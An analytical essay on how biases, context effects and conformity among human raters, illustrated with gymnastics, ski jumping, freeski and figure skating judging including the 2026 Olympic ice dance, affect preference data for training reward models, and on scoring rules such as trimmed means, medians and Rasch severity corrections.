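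Adding an alternative can change the learned ranking even when no rater changes their mind. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows this with simulated preferences. A policy trained on data with only two options nearly always chose the majority's favourite, while one trained on data that included a third option nearly always chose the other of the original two.

The cause is that a single set of scores has to summarise the preferences of raters who disagree. Suppose 55% of raters prefer B to R, 55% prefer B to G, and 90% prefer R to G. With only B and R in the data, B scores higher. With all three pairs equally common, R wins 135 of every 200 comparisons it appears in and B wins 110 of every 200, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks R first. The result should not depend on whether the developer happened to include G, even though one could defend R as the option that fewer people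 strongly dislike. *Jackpot!* proposes a voting rule, the maximal lottery, which chooses the option, or random mixture of options, that no alternative beats on average. In the simulation, it chose B with or without G.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the different types of rater who made them, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. But the more answers a rater ranks together, the more opportunity there is for one answer to affect how the rater judges another, which is why *Pairwise or Pointwise?* considers the influence of a third answer especially relevant to rankings.

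### Choosing what raters compare with

Varied pairings are the most direct remedy for context effects in choices. Each answer should be compared with good, middling and poor answers, including some of similar quality to its own. The drawback is that close comparisons produce more disagreement. But a developer who kept only clear-cut pairs for training, as TASTE did for its test, would keep the pairs in which a poor answer is most likely to make the other look better than it is.

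A developer can measure how the previous answer affects a rating by showing raters the same middling reference answer, placed randomly after a strong answer for some and after a weak one for others. A higher average rating after the strong answer indicates assimilation, and a lower one indicates contrast. The developer doesn't need to know what rating the answer deserves. With 400 ratings in each group, the difference has a standard error of 0.07 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the one in the essay marks would be only just detectable. No rater should see the same reference answer twice, because Ste-Marie's gymnastics judges were influenced by what they had seen a week earlier.

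Anchor examples are sample answers that illustrate points on the scale. They give every rater the same comparison from the start. The simplest version is to show raters the best and worst examples first, which takes little enough effort to repeat at each session. The handball experiment is encouraging but small, and it tested only the extremes. Fasold and colleagues say their theory makes no prediction about average examples.

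Anchors can also introduce errors. Whoever chooses them influences every rater, so a lawyer who picks only long memos as examples of excellence could teach the whole workforce to favour length. Anchors also go out of date. If the best anchor is worth 8 and a new model's answers are worth 8 to 10, raters may give them all the top mark, and the reward model will learn nothing about how those answers differ. Replacing the anchors solves this but shifts the scale, so the developer again needs some old answers in the new batch to measure the change.

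Anchors help less when raters choose between two answers, because the other answer remains in view. Developers can check for its influence by having different raters score some of the same answers, each on its own. If raters choose A over B but the separate scores favor B by more than chance would explain, the format has affected the order, and the developer has to decide which kind of judgment the policy should learn from.

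## Conformity among judges and the rating of judges

Judges may also adjust their marks to match the other judges'. Federations treat close agreement within a panel as a sign of good judging, and some now rate judges partly by how close their marks are to their colleagues'. Developers can use the same method to rate the people who label model outputs. But two judges may agree because they saw the same faults or because one of them did not want to stand out.

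### When judges can see each other's marks

In some sports, judges learn their colleagues' scores after each performance and before they mark the next one, a practice called open feedback. Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, tested its effect on 27 certified judges, randomly divided into panels of up to five. Every panel marked the same 30 videotaped performances in two phases of 15. Some panels had feedback in both phases, some in only one, and some in neither. In the first phase, judges who knew their colleagues' scores agreed more closely than judges who did not.

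The second phase helps to explain why. Judges who treat colleagues' marks as information about the right standard should keep to that standard after the feedback stops, while judges who only want to avoid standing out no longer need to conform. In rope skipping, the extra agreement disappeared when the feedback stopped, so Boen and colleagues attribute it to social pressure. The extra agreement lasted in an earlier experiment with synchronised swimming judges and in a later one with 23 Flemish gymnastics judges, who marked 30 vaults under the same design. The researchers concluded that the gymnastics judges were unsure of the correct marks and had learned from each other.

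All three experiments found that feedback increases agreement, but the explanation is less certain. Panels had up to five judges, so 27 judges may have formed only six panels, and 23 judges only five, spread over four combinations of conditions. With so few panels, one unusual panel could have determined whether the agreement appeared to last.

Judo judges face more direct pressure to conform, because a higher-status referee announces a score and two other judges must publicly correct it if they disagree. In *Judges in judo conform to the referee because of the reactive feedback*, a 2013 experiment, 20 certified judges scored two sets of 11 ambiguous video sequences, one with the referee's score and one without. They departed from the referee's score at least 10% less when they knew it. The sequences came from training material and were chosen to be hard, so the effect may be smaller when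 the right score is obvious.

In a 2008 study of the World Figure Skating Championships from 2001 to 2003, Lee found that judges also conformed to the rest of the panel. Lee suggested that this was because national federations do not reappoint judges whose marks are far from everyone else's. This would give judges a reason to conform even when they can't see the other marks, provided they can guess them.

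Gymnastics now prevents the most direct copying. According to *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent*, the sport's 2009 rules do not let judges see each other's execution scores. The two judges who assess a routine's content still agree on a joint score, so it is impossible to calculate either judge's reliability. A labelling company loses the same information if it stores only the answer that two experts agreed on after discussion.

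### How agreement can mislead

Suppose five judges each judge a performance with an independent error of 0.20 points. The table shows what happens if they keep their own scores, move halfway towards the panel's average, or move halfway towards the score of one colleague, such as a respected senior judge.

| What the judges do | Spread of their marks | Error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to their own readings | 0.20 | 0.09 |
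| Move halfway to the panel's average | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Move halfway to one colleague's mark | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Conformity halves the spread in both cases without making the panel more accurate. When the judges follow one colleague, the panel becomes less accurate, and its five marks are only as informative as two and a half independent ones. Someone who treated the marks as independent would estimate the error of the average at 0.04, a third of its real size. The colleague's biases also affect the other marks. If that judge adds 0.3 points for a famous athlete, the average rises by 0.18 instead of 0.06.

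Open feedback is less harmful than this example, because judges see their colleagues' marks only after giving their own. They can't copy the mark for that performance, but they can later copy how strict their colleagues are or which faults they punish. Copying strictness is a form of calibration and may be useful where different panels mark different athletes, but if judges copy a mistaken view of a fault, the whole panel will be wrong about it.

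Expert raters are more like the judo judges if they see someone else's verdict before recording their own, as when a senior lawyer checks a junior's choice. In TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues compared researchers only with people who had not heard their discussion, to avoid counting this kind of agreement.

### How gymnastics rates its judges

In 2006, the international gymnastics federation began work on a program to rate its judges. Heiniger and Mercier later rebuilt its statistical core, using marks from 2013 to 2016. The federation uses the ratings to give judges feedback, to choose judges for major events and to look for cheating. It also tests judges with examinations, but the one for execution in men's gymnastics covers only 30 routines, whereas the program can track a judge over thousands of marks.

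Judges agree more closely on excellent routines than on mediocre ones, so an error of 0.3 points is more unusual on an excellent routine. A rating of judges has to account for this, because one based on raw errors would favour judges who happened to work at finals.

The method starts by estimating a control score, c, for each routine. This is the median of all the available marks, including any from reference judges, whom the federation picks by hand, and from later reviews. A judge's error is the judge's mark minus c. Heiniger and Mercier then group routines by control score, measure how widely the errors vary in each group, and fit a curve to the results:

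expected error = α + β × e^(γc)

Here α, β and γ are estimated from the data, and "expected error" means the standard deviation of judges' errors at that level. The program never uses a value below 0.05, because the curve can reach zero before the top of the scale. For artistic gymnastics as a whole, the curve typically differs from the measured values by only about 0.015 points.

Dividing each error by the expected error puts all of a judge's marks on the same footing. The judge's overall rating, called the marking score, is

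marking score = √(average of (error / expected error)²)

A judge who always matched the control score would get 0, and one whose errors were always the expected size would get 1. Squaring gives large errors extra weight.

In men's artistic gymnastics, the expected error is 0.24 for a control score of 8.0 and 0.09 for one of 9.5, according to the Heiniger and Mercier study that used this scaling to measure favouritism towards compatriots. Suppose two judges each mark one routine at each level, and each is wrong by 0.3 on one routine and 0.1 on the other.

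| | Error at 8.0 | Error at 9.5 | Error / expected error | Marking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.25 and 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Judge B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.42 and 3.33 | 2.38 |

Their raw errors are the same size, but Judge B's marking score is twice as high because an error of 0.3 is very unusual for a routine that good. The federation would need many more marks before drawing any conclusion about either judge.

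The expected error also depends on the apparatus. Judges make larger errors on the pommel horse than on vault or floor, and the federation thinks it very unlikely that this is because the pommel horse has worse judges. Heiniger and Mercier therefore fit a separate curve for each apparatus, so that a score of 1 means an average judge on every apparatus.

### Finding suspicious marks

An erratic judge may be honest, and an accurate one may cheat now and then. If the program flagged every mark more than two expected errors from the control score, it would mostly catch erratic judges. It therefore multiplies the limit by the judge's own marking score and flags a mark when

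size of error > 2 × expected error × marking score

The rule never flags errors of 0.1 or less. For a routine worth 9.5, the limit is 0.18 for an average judge, so an error of 0.3 is flagged. For a judge with a marking score of 1.7, the limit is 0.31, so the same error is not flagged. For a very accurate judge with a score of 0.6, an error of 0.3 would be flagged even on a routine worth 8.0. The rule flags about 5% of marks.

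A flag does not prove dishonesty, because the judge may have made an honest mistake or the rest of the panel may have been wrong. The federation reviews the video of performances on which judges strongly disagree, and very rarely imposes sanctions. Labelling companies could similarly ask another expert to look at the output before discarding an unusual label or warning the rater.

Heiniger and Mercier also considered rating judges by whether they put the gymnasts in the right order. They simulated 1,000 average judges marking the eight finalists on men's floor at the 2016 Olympics. One measure counted the swaps of neighbouring gymnasts needed to turn a judge's ranking into the correct one. A mix-up between two gymnasts 0.1 points apart counted as much as one between two gymnasts a full point apart, so some good judges were rated poorly because of bad luck. Weighting each swap by the gap in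 marks brought the measure closer to the marking score, which made it largely redundant. The federation stopped using rankings to monitor judges.

The ratings also gave the federation reason to doubt its choice of reference judges. These judges had more power than ordinary panel judges when the two groups disagreed, but in artistic gymnastics their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary judges. In the other disciplines with reference judges, they were either indistinguishable or worse. Developers should likewise check whether senior reviewers are more accurate before letting them overrule other raters. The test is slightly biased against reference judges, though, because there are usually two of them and five ordinary judges. If the reference judges noticed a fault that the others missed, the median would reflect the majority's scores, and the reference judges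 would be counted as wrong.

### When the panel is wrong

The same weakness affects every rating that measures judges against their panel. Suppose a gymnast deserves 8.0, but three of five judges miss a fault. The marks are 8.0, 8.1, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.6, so the control score is 8.5. The expected error at that level is 0.20, so the judge who gave the correct mark appears to be off by 2.5 times that amount, while two of the judges who missed the fault appear to have made no error.

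Over hundreds of routines, random mistakes of this kind will mostly average out, but biases that judges share will remain. A judge who isn't swayed by a famous athlete's reputation, or who reliably notices something that most others overlook, will look slightly inaccurate year after year. The method also can't measure how good judges are in absolute terms, since half of the judges on an apparatus would be rated better than the median judge even if all of them were terrible.

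Video reviews after the competition can supply better control scores if the reviews are good. Heiniger and Mercier report that gymnastics committees used between two and seven reviewers. Some committees averaged the reviewers' scores, while others had the reviewers discuss and agree on one score. Such discussion risks replacing conformity among the panel's judges with conformity among the reviewers.

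In a later study of eight sports, Heiniger and Mercier suggest applying the same analysis to critics of wine, films and music. They acknowledge that these fields have no clear control score, so the analysis would identify critics whose scores differ from the others'. Much expert labelling also lacks a clear control score. A tax lawyer who disagrees with colleagues about whether a deduction is legal may be making an error that somebody can check, but one who disagrees about which of two memos is more persuasive may just have different taste.

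### Skating's new rankings

Such ratings will soon have greater consequences in figure skating. At its June congress, the sport's governing body, the International Skating Union (ISU), announced a system to assess judges' accuracy, consistency and fairness. The system, developed with an outside partner, Maelstrom, uses three seasons of data from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges (ISU, 2026). Starting in the 2026/27 season, the ISU will use the resulting rankings to appoint judges for the World Championships, and it plans to extend this to other major events later. In July, it created a new post, Head of Officials, whose duties include both evaluating and appointing judges (ISU, 2026).

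Ranking every judge can expose bias that waiting for scandals would miss. The ISU suspended two Chinese judges for favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, found that both were biased, but so were many other judges, some of whom were worse.

Long records can also reveal a bias too small to make any single mark look suspicious. *Scoring bias at the national level*, a discussion on the fan forum Golden Skate, quotes a disciplinary decision against a judge whose marks were inside the "corridor", the accepted range around the panel's marks, but higher overall. If a judge adds half the usual error to every mark for certain skaters, few of those marks will stand out, but after 16 of them the average excess is twice its standard error.

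The ISU's announcement does not give a formula for accuracy. *ISU Congress 2026* (cocteautwin, 2026), a fan's notes on Maelstrom's presentation posted on the same forum, gives more detail. According to the notes, about 15 to 20 of the 51 judges at the 2026 Olympics significantly favoured their compatriots. The notes also describe a plan to add expert feedback during the 2026/27 season, because a judge who differs from the panel is sometimes right. They are not an official record, and they give four seasons of data where the ISU gives three. But if they are correct, the designers know that a score close to the panel's is not necessarily accurate.

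Expert feedback could protect a judge who is right when the rest of the panel is wrong, as long as someone reviews the performance. If reviewers look only at performances where the judges disagreed, they will miss those where the whole panel made the same mistake. A random sample would include some of these.

The rankings may also change how judges behave. The first rankings use marks that judges gave before the ISU announced that rankings would affect appointments. Now a judge who wants to work at the World Championships has a reason to predict the other judges' marks. Suppose a judge thinks a champion's performance deserves 7.0 but expects the others to give about 7.6. If the ranking rewards closeness to the panel, giving 7.6 is better for the judge's career. If enough judges reason this way, the champion gets 7.6 even if nobody thinks the performance deserved it, and the panel looks accurate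 in the data. Lee's explanation of conformity in skating suggests that this is a realistic risk, though nobody can yet know how judges will respond to the new system.

### Rating raters by agreement

A company that supplies expert labels can hire, pay or drop raters according to how often they agree with colleagues. Paying for agreement creates the same incentive to conform as skating's rankings. A rater who prefers answer B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A will earn a bonus for agreement more often by choosing A.

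Even honest raters can get misleading agreement rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two unbiased raters who choose independently will agree on 53% of comparisons if the better answer leads by 0.5, and on 79% if it leads by 2. A rater given mostly close comparisons will therefore look worse than one given easy ones. As in gymnastics, the remedy is to compare each rater's agreement rate with the rate expected for the items that person marked. The company also needs enough data, because after 100 comparisons an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, which is too large to distinguish a good rater from a slightly better one.

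Removing raters who often disagree with their colleagues can also remove one side of a real disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters belong to one school of thought and 30% to another, and each rater favours the answer from their own school by 2.0 in log-odds when the answers are otherwise equally good. Majority raters then agree with a randomly chosen colleague 62% of the time, and minority raters 38% of the time. A company that drops every rater whose agreement rate is below 50% would remove the whole minority.

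| Raters kept | Majority's answer wins | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65% | 0.63 |
| Only those who agree at least half the time | 88% | 2.00 |

The filter more than triples the learned bias, although no rater has changed their mind. It also raises average agreement from 55% to 79%, which makes the data look better by the usual measure.

### Correcting for severity

A company that collects ratings can correct for strict and lenient raters instead of dropping them. The marking score used in gymnastics combines severity and noise. Its square is the square of a judge's average scaled error plus the variance of those errors. A judge whose scaled errors average 0.8 on the strict side, with a standard deviation of 0.6, gets a marking score of 1.0, the same as a judge with no severity and a standard deviation of 1.0. The strict judge is more useful to the company, which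 can subtract the severity and be left with more consistent scores.

The gymnastics federation reasonably counts severity as an error, since it expects judges to apply the rules as written. The problem is also small in gymnastics. Heiniger and Mercier found that severity is generally below 0.02 points, though it reaches 0.2 for some judges. Raters with a looser rubric could easily differ more in severity.

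The standard tool for estimating severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For a rating scale with steps such as 1 to 5, it can be written as

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

P_k is the chance that the rater gives a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the chance that the rater gives a score of k−1. Quality is a property of the output, difficulty of the criterion, and severity of the rater. The threshold measures how hard it is to move up from a score of k−1 to k. These four terms are in log-odds, like the scores in the Bradley–Terry model.

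Suppose an output has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. When choosing between those two scores, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 will choose 4 with odds of e^1.0, or 73% of the time. A strict rater with a severity of 0.5 will do so 50% of the time. Once the model has estimated both severities, it can attribute the difference in scores to the raters and give the output a single quality. Researchers have begun to apply this to AI. In 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol used many-facet Rasch models in work on rating hateful comments, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used them to estimate the severity of people who rate AI outputs.

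The estimates depend on how the company assigns the work. Several people have to rate some of the same outputs so that the model can separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the answers, and these overlaps have to link all the raters, directly or through other raters. The model also measures severity relative to the other raters, usually by setting the average to zero, so it can't detect that all of them are too lenient. It gives each rater one constant severity, so correcting for severity leaves other biases in place. If a rater gives extra credit only to confident answers, the model needs an additional term for that combination of rater and cue.

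Rasch models can also be used to check for conformity. An analyst can divide the squared difference between each actual and predicted score by the model's expected variance, then average the results for each rater. This average is close to the square of the gymnastics marking score and should be about 1. A much higher value indicates an erratic rater, while a much lower one means the rater is more predictable than an independent judge should be, perhaps because they are copying others or avoiding the ends of the scale. A value near 0 would therefore be a reason to investigate, even though a gymnastics marking score of 0 stands for a perfect judge.

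### Inconsistency and disagreement

Raters may agree with each other at a low rate because they have different views or because each is inconsistent. A company can help distinguish these causes by showing raters some of the same comparisons again later. If two raters have the same chance of choosing each answer, they should agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. Suppose two doctors each repeat 90% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 65%. Carelessness can't explain the gap, so they probably have different views about what makes a good answer. If they also repeat only 65% of their own choices, they may have the same views but apply them unreliably.

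Repeats should come long after the first viewing and with the answers in a new order, because raters who remember what they chose will look more consistent than they are. Ste-Marie and Valiquette's experiments suggest that even a week may not be long enough. Careful experts will also choose inconsistently between two answers they find equally good, so the test should include comparisons with a clear difference.

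Filtering out inconsistent raters is easier to defend than filtering out dissenters, but it can still change the data a great deal. In a study from April 2026, dropping inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority labels for harm, though this does not show whether the new labels were better or worse.

Such flips could correct errors, but they could also occur because one group of raters is inconsistent more often. Suppose 60 raters consider a joke harmless and 40 consider it harmful. If the filter removes half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the verdict changes from 60–40 for harmless to 36–30 for harmful. The removed raters may have been new to the task or working in a second language, and their opinion of the joke may still be sincere. Before using a filter, a developer should compare the labels with and without it and check which kinds of raters it removes.

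### Giving some choices less weight

Instead of removing raters, a developer can assume that some choices are less reliable than others. Horter and colleagues proposed this in May 2026. They vary the number that multiplies the score gap, written here as β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

A choice that is likely to reflect a cognitive bias can then have a lower β and less influence on the reward model.

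How well this works depends on the remaining choices. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, and half of the labels come from raters who lean towards B by 0.5 while the other half come from neutral raters. If β is 1 for all labels, the reward model learns a gap of 0.25 in favour of B. If the developer correctly identifies the labels from biased raters and sets β to 0.25 for them, the gap falls to 0.12.

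If every label has the same bias, however, lowering β for all of them makes the result worse. B still wins 62.2% of the time, but a lower β means that people respond only weakly to differences in quality, so the model needs a larger difference to fit the same win rate. With β at 0.25, the learned gap rises from 0.5 to 2.0. A developer can limit this by restricting the size of the scores, but can't remove the bias by treating everyone as equally unreliable.

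Detecting a bias that raters share requires test items whose right answers do not come from the raters. For example, a developer can take a sound contract, make a second version with an essential clause removed and the style polished, and include the pair among the ordinary comparisons. If most experts choose the polished version, they are wrong despite their agreement, and a rater who chooses the original deserves more weight despite being an outlier.

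## Trimmed means and medians

A federation can also limit a biased judge's influence without finding out who is biased, by changing the formula that combines the marks. Ski jumping and figure skating use a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest marks. A median uses only the middle mark. Either formula might weaken the effect of a biased mark or discourage judges from giving one.

### What one exaggerated mark does

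In ski jumping, five judges mark each jump for style and the middle three marks count. Suppose the honest marks are 17.0, 17.5, 17.5, 18.0 and 18.0, so the middle three add up to 53.0. If one of the judges who thought the jump was worth 17.5 gives it 19.0 instead, the formula drops the 19.0 but counts an 18.0 that it would otherwise have dropped, so the total rises to 53.5.

That half point is all the judge can gain. A mark of 18.0 or 20.0 would have had the same effect as 19.0. The next table shows how much each formula's result rises, depending on which judge exaggerates.

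| Honest mark of the judge who gives 19.0 | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.0 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 17.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 18.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The median can rise the most here because it jumps from one half-point mark to the next. To compare the formulas more fairly, suppose five judges mark on a continuous scale, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and one of them adds a fixed bonus for compatriots. Over many performances, the panel's score rises on average by these amounts:

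| Judge's bonus | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Trimming limits how much a very biased judge can change the score, but it barely weakens a small bias. A mark with a small bonus is often still among the middle three. It then counts for a third of the score instead of a fifth, which makes up for the times when the formula drops it. The compatriot effects measured in sport are mostly between 0.13 and 0.50 in this unit, so trimming removes almost none of the average favouritism from the results. It is more useful against the few judges whose bias is several times larger.

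Both formulas also discard some information from honest judges. When no judge is biased, the panel's score in this example has a typical error of 0.45 with the plain mean, 0.48 with the trimmed mean and 0.54 with the median.

### When a median rewards honesty

The main argument for the median is its effect on judges' incentives. Suppose one judge thinks the same jump is worth 17.5 and wants the panel's score to be exactly that. The other four judges have given 17.0, 17.5, 18.0 and 18.0.

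| This judge's mark | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 (honest) | 17.6 | 17.67 | 17.5 |
| 17.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The judge gets the desired score under either kind of mean by marking the jump lower than it deserves, but an honest mark is enough under the median.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied voters who each report only their favourite outcome. If the median is above a voter's favourite, the voter can move it only by voting above it, which pushes it further away. The reverse holds if the median is below the favourite. Honesty is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do, a property called strategy-proofness. Moulin also showed that every strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats all voters alike amounts to taking the median of the real ballots and some fixed ones.

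The theorem assumes that outcomes lie along a single line, that voters care only about the outcome, and that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite outcome and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to several dimensions, provided that what a voter wants on one dimension doesn't depend on the others. A judge who wants one skater to beat another breaks this condition, because the ideal score for the first skater depends on what the second receives.

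In the theorem, "honest" also means only that voters report the outcome they want. A judge who wants a compatriot to score 20 is honest in this sense if they report 20. The median removes the reason to exaggerate beyond the score a judge wants, but it doesn't make a partisan judge want the score the jump deserves.

Trimmed means have no such guarantee. Krumer and colleagues explain that trimming gives a partisan judge conflicting incentives. The judge can still help a compatriot by giving the highest mark, as in the ski-jumping example, but a judge who wants to look impartial would prefer a mark that isn't trimmed. They cite two laboratory experiments in which people reported how they wanted to divide a budget between public projects. In one, more people reported honestly under a median than under a plain mean. In the other, everyone misreported, but their reports were closer to their true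 wishes as the trimming increased. However, dividing a budget is a matter of taste, whereas judges are supposed to be estimating the same thing.

### Freeski halfpipe before and after trimming

Krumer and colleagues were the first to test this with real judges, in freeski halfpipe. Skiers perform tricks along a channel of snow, and each judge gives the whole run a mark out of 100. The score used to be the average of five marks. From the 2018/19 season, panels had six judges, or occasionally seven, and the highest and lowest marks no longer counted. The published results show those marks crossed out, so everyone can see whose marks were dropped.

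The data cover 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs at major competitions between 2012/13 and 2023/24. As usual, the analysis compares each judge with the rest of the panel, but it allows each judge's severity to change from season to season. Judges gave compatriots an extra 0.365 points before trimming and 0.125 points afterwards, though the second figure is not significantly different from zero.

Compatriot judges also became less likely to give the panel's highest mark. Before trimming, they gave the highest of the five marks 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from unbiased judges. After trimming, with six judges, the expected share was 16.7%. Compatriot judges gave the highest mark 19.4% of the time in men's competitions, a difference that could be chance, and 21.2% in women's, which was still significantly too high.

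Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming made the judges more sincere. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the fall from 0.365 to 0.125 suggests. The fall itself is 0.240 points with a standard error of 0.168, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.57 to a rise of about 0.09. One estimate can be significant and another not without the two being significantly different. The results also vary a lot between types of competition:

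| Competitions | Before trimming | With trimming | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | 0.125 | −0.240 (0.168) |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 (0.220) |
| Men's qualifications | 0.214 | 0.136 | −0.078 (0.178) |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 (0.495) |
| Women's qualifications | 0.387 | −0.016 | −0.403 (0.247) |

Only the change in men's finals is significant at the 5% level. The estimated change in favouritism in women's finals is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a large fall.

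Other things changed at about the same time, including the size of the panel, but panel size probably explains little of the fall in bias. Krumer and colleagues show that if the sixth judge always agreed with the compatriot judge, and nobody else changed their marks, the measured bias would fall by 20%. The actual fall was 66%, and the sixth judge has no obvious reason to side with the compatriot.

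The gap alert is harder to rule out. Since 2019/20, software has warned the head judge when marks for a run are unusually far apart. Trimming had been in use for only one season before then, so the effects of the two changes are almost impossible to separate. Krumer and colleagues note that the spread of marks within a run did not shrink after the alert was introduced. This suggests that judges did not become more cautious in general, but they could still have become more cautious about favouring compatriots.

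The judges also changed. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 judged before the reform and 38 after it, so only 12 judged in both periods. Some of the fall in favouritism may have come from new judges who were already less partial. Comparing how those 12 scored before and after the reform would show whether the same people had changed. Snowboard halfpipe could provide another check, because it has always used trimming. If favouritism fell there too after 2018, trimming was probably not the cause.

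The amounts are small in any case. A bonus of 0.365 points from one judge in five raises a run's score by 0.07 points out of 100.

### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

At the Milan Cortina Winter Olympics in February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance by 1.43 points, ahead of Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States. They won the first part, the rhythm dance, by 0.46 points and the second, the free dance, by 0.97. The Associated Press reported that the French judge had put the French couple nearly eight points ahead in the free dance, and Pro Football Network gave her totals as 137.45 and 129.74.

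The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), the official record of the free dance, lists the judges only by number, but judge 1's marks add up to within 0.01 of those totals. Five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead, one of them by only about 0.02 points.

Trimming did little to reduce the effect of judge 1's marks because the formula doesn't use a judge's total. Nine judges marked each couple on nine elements, such as lifts and spins, and on three broader components, and the formula trims the nine marks for each of these separately. For the Americans' combination lift, the judges gave 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 and 4 for execution. Dropping one 4 and one 5 leaves an average of 4.57, which was worth 4.39 points. Judge 1 was one of four judges who gave a 4, and three of those 4s still counted.

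The same thing happened throughout the free dance. Judge 1's mark matched the panel's median on all nine French elements. On seven of the nine American elements, it was one grade below the median, and each time at least one other judge gave the same low mark. Together those seven grades were worth about 5.9 points. Judge 1 was also a quarter of a point above the median on two French components and a quarter of a point below it on two American ones, which accounts for another 2 points. In all 24 sets of marks, judge 1 was alone at an extreme only once, with a 9.50 for the Americans' presentation.

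Because the record gives every judge's marks, anyone can recalculate the result with other formulas. The table uses the marks for the free dance and, for the rhythm dance, the marks in the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater*. A negative number means the Americans would have led.

| Formula applied to each set of marks | French lead, rhythm dance | French lead, free dance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
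| Plain mean | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean (official) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Median | −1.08 | −0.23 | −1.31 |

The couples were close enough for the choice of formula to decide the winner. Trimming slightly increased the French lead, while a median would have given the Americans the gold medal. That doesn't show the Americans deserved it, because execution marks are whole grades and a median of them can depend on one judge. The median of five 5s and four 4s is 5, but if one judge changes a 5 to a 4, it falls to 4, a difference worth about a point on some elements.

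Part of the margin came from technical specialists rather than the judges. According to *Results Book FSK*, the official results book, these specialists identify the elements and their difficulty. They credited the French couple with a higher level on one step sequence in the rhythm dance, which was worth 0.75 points under any of these formulas.

AP reported that the Americans would have won if the French judge's scores had been removed entirely. The records partly support this. If judge 1's marks are removed from the free dance only, and the remaining eight are trimmed in the same way, the Americans win that dance by about 0.1 points but lose overall by about 0.4. If her marks are removed from both dances, they win overall by about 0.5. This assumes that she was also the judge who gave the French their widest lead in the rhythm dance, where the record again lists judges only by number. But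 in a contest this close, removing one judge can easily change the result, and removing the judge who most favoured the Americans would have increased the French lead.

The ISU defended the result, saying that judges on any panel normally give a range of scores, that it uses several mechanisms to limit the effect of such differences, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". We cannot tell from the marks alone why judge 1 preferred the French couple, because a judge who sincerely thought they were much better could have given the same marks. In October, Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) ("ISU to consider letting skaters challenge judges' marks") reported that the ISU would discuss letting skaters contest their marks.

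### Trimming expert labels

Trimming expert labels requires at least three per item, and preferably more, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair. With a budget of 10,000 labels, a developer could label 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. Dropping the highest and lowest label for each pair in the second set would discard 4,000 labels. Trimming across different items instead would remove the best and worst answers along with the most biased raters.

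Trimming also works poorly on choices between two answers, because there are no extreme values to drop. The median of five votes is the majority's choice. Suppose two answers are equally good and every rater leans towards B by 0.5 in log-odds. Each rater chooses B 62% of the time, but a majority of five chooses it 72% of the time. A reward model trained on majority votes therefore learns a gap of 0.95 instead of 0.5. Majority voting also enlarges real differences in quality by nearly the same factor, so the bias relative to those differences is about as large as before.

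None of these formulas removes a bias that most raters share. In the next table, nine raters would all give an answer the same score, except that some add 0.5 for a confident tone. The table shows how much of that bonus remains in the combined score.

| Raters who add 0.5 | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
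| 9 of 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When most raters share a bias, trimming and medians make it worse, because they discard some or all of the marks from raters who don't share it. They can therefore undo the benefit of a mixed pool. In the earlier example with 70% of raters from one school and 30% from another, combining everyone's choices left a gap of only 0.20 in favour of the majority school. If a developer estimated the gap for each rater and took the median, the result would be the full 0.50.

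Trimming is most useful when a developer has several ratings of each output and worries about occasional wild errors, such as a rater reading the scale upside down. It is poor at catching a consistent bias, which may be visible only in a rater's total, as it was with judge 1 in the free dance.

### Labellers who want to steer the policy

Some labellers may deliberately misreport their preferences to make the finished model behave in a certain way. A person with strong political views could mark every answer that supports those views as better, however badly written. Paid experts may rarely do this, but the risk is greater when a company trains a model on its users' ratings.

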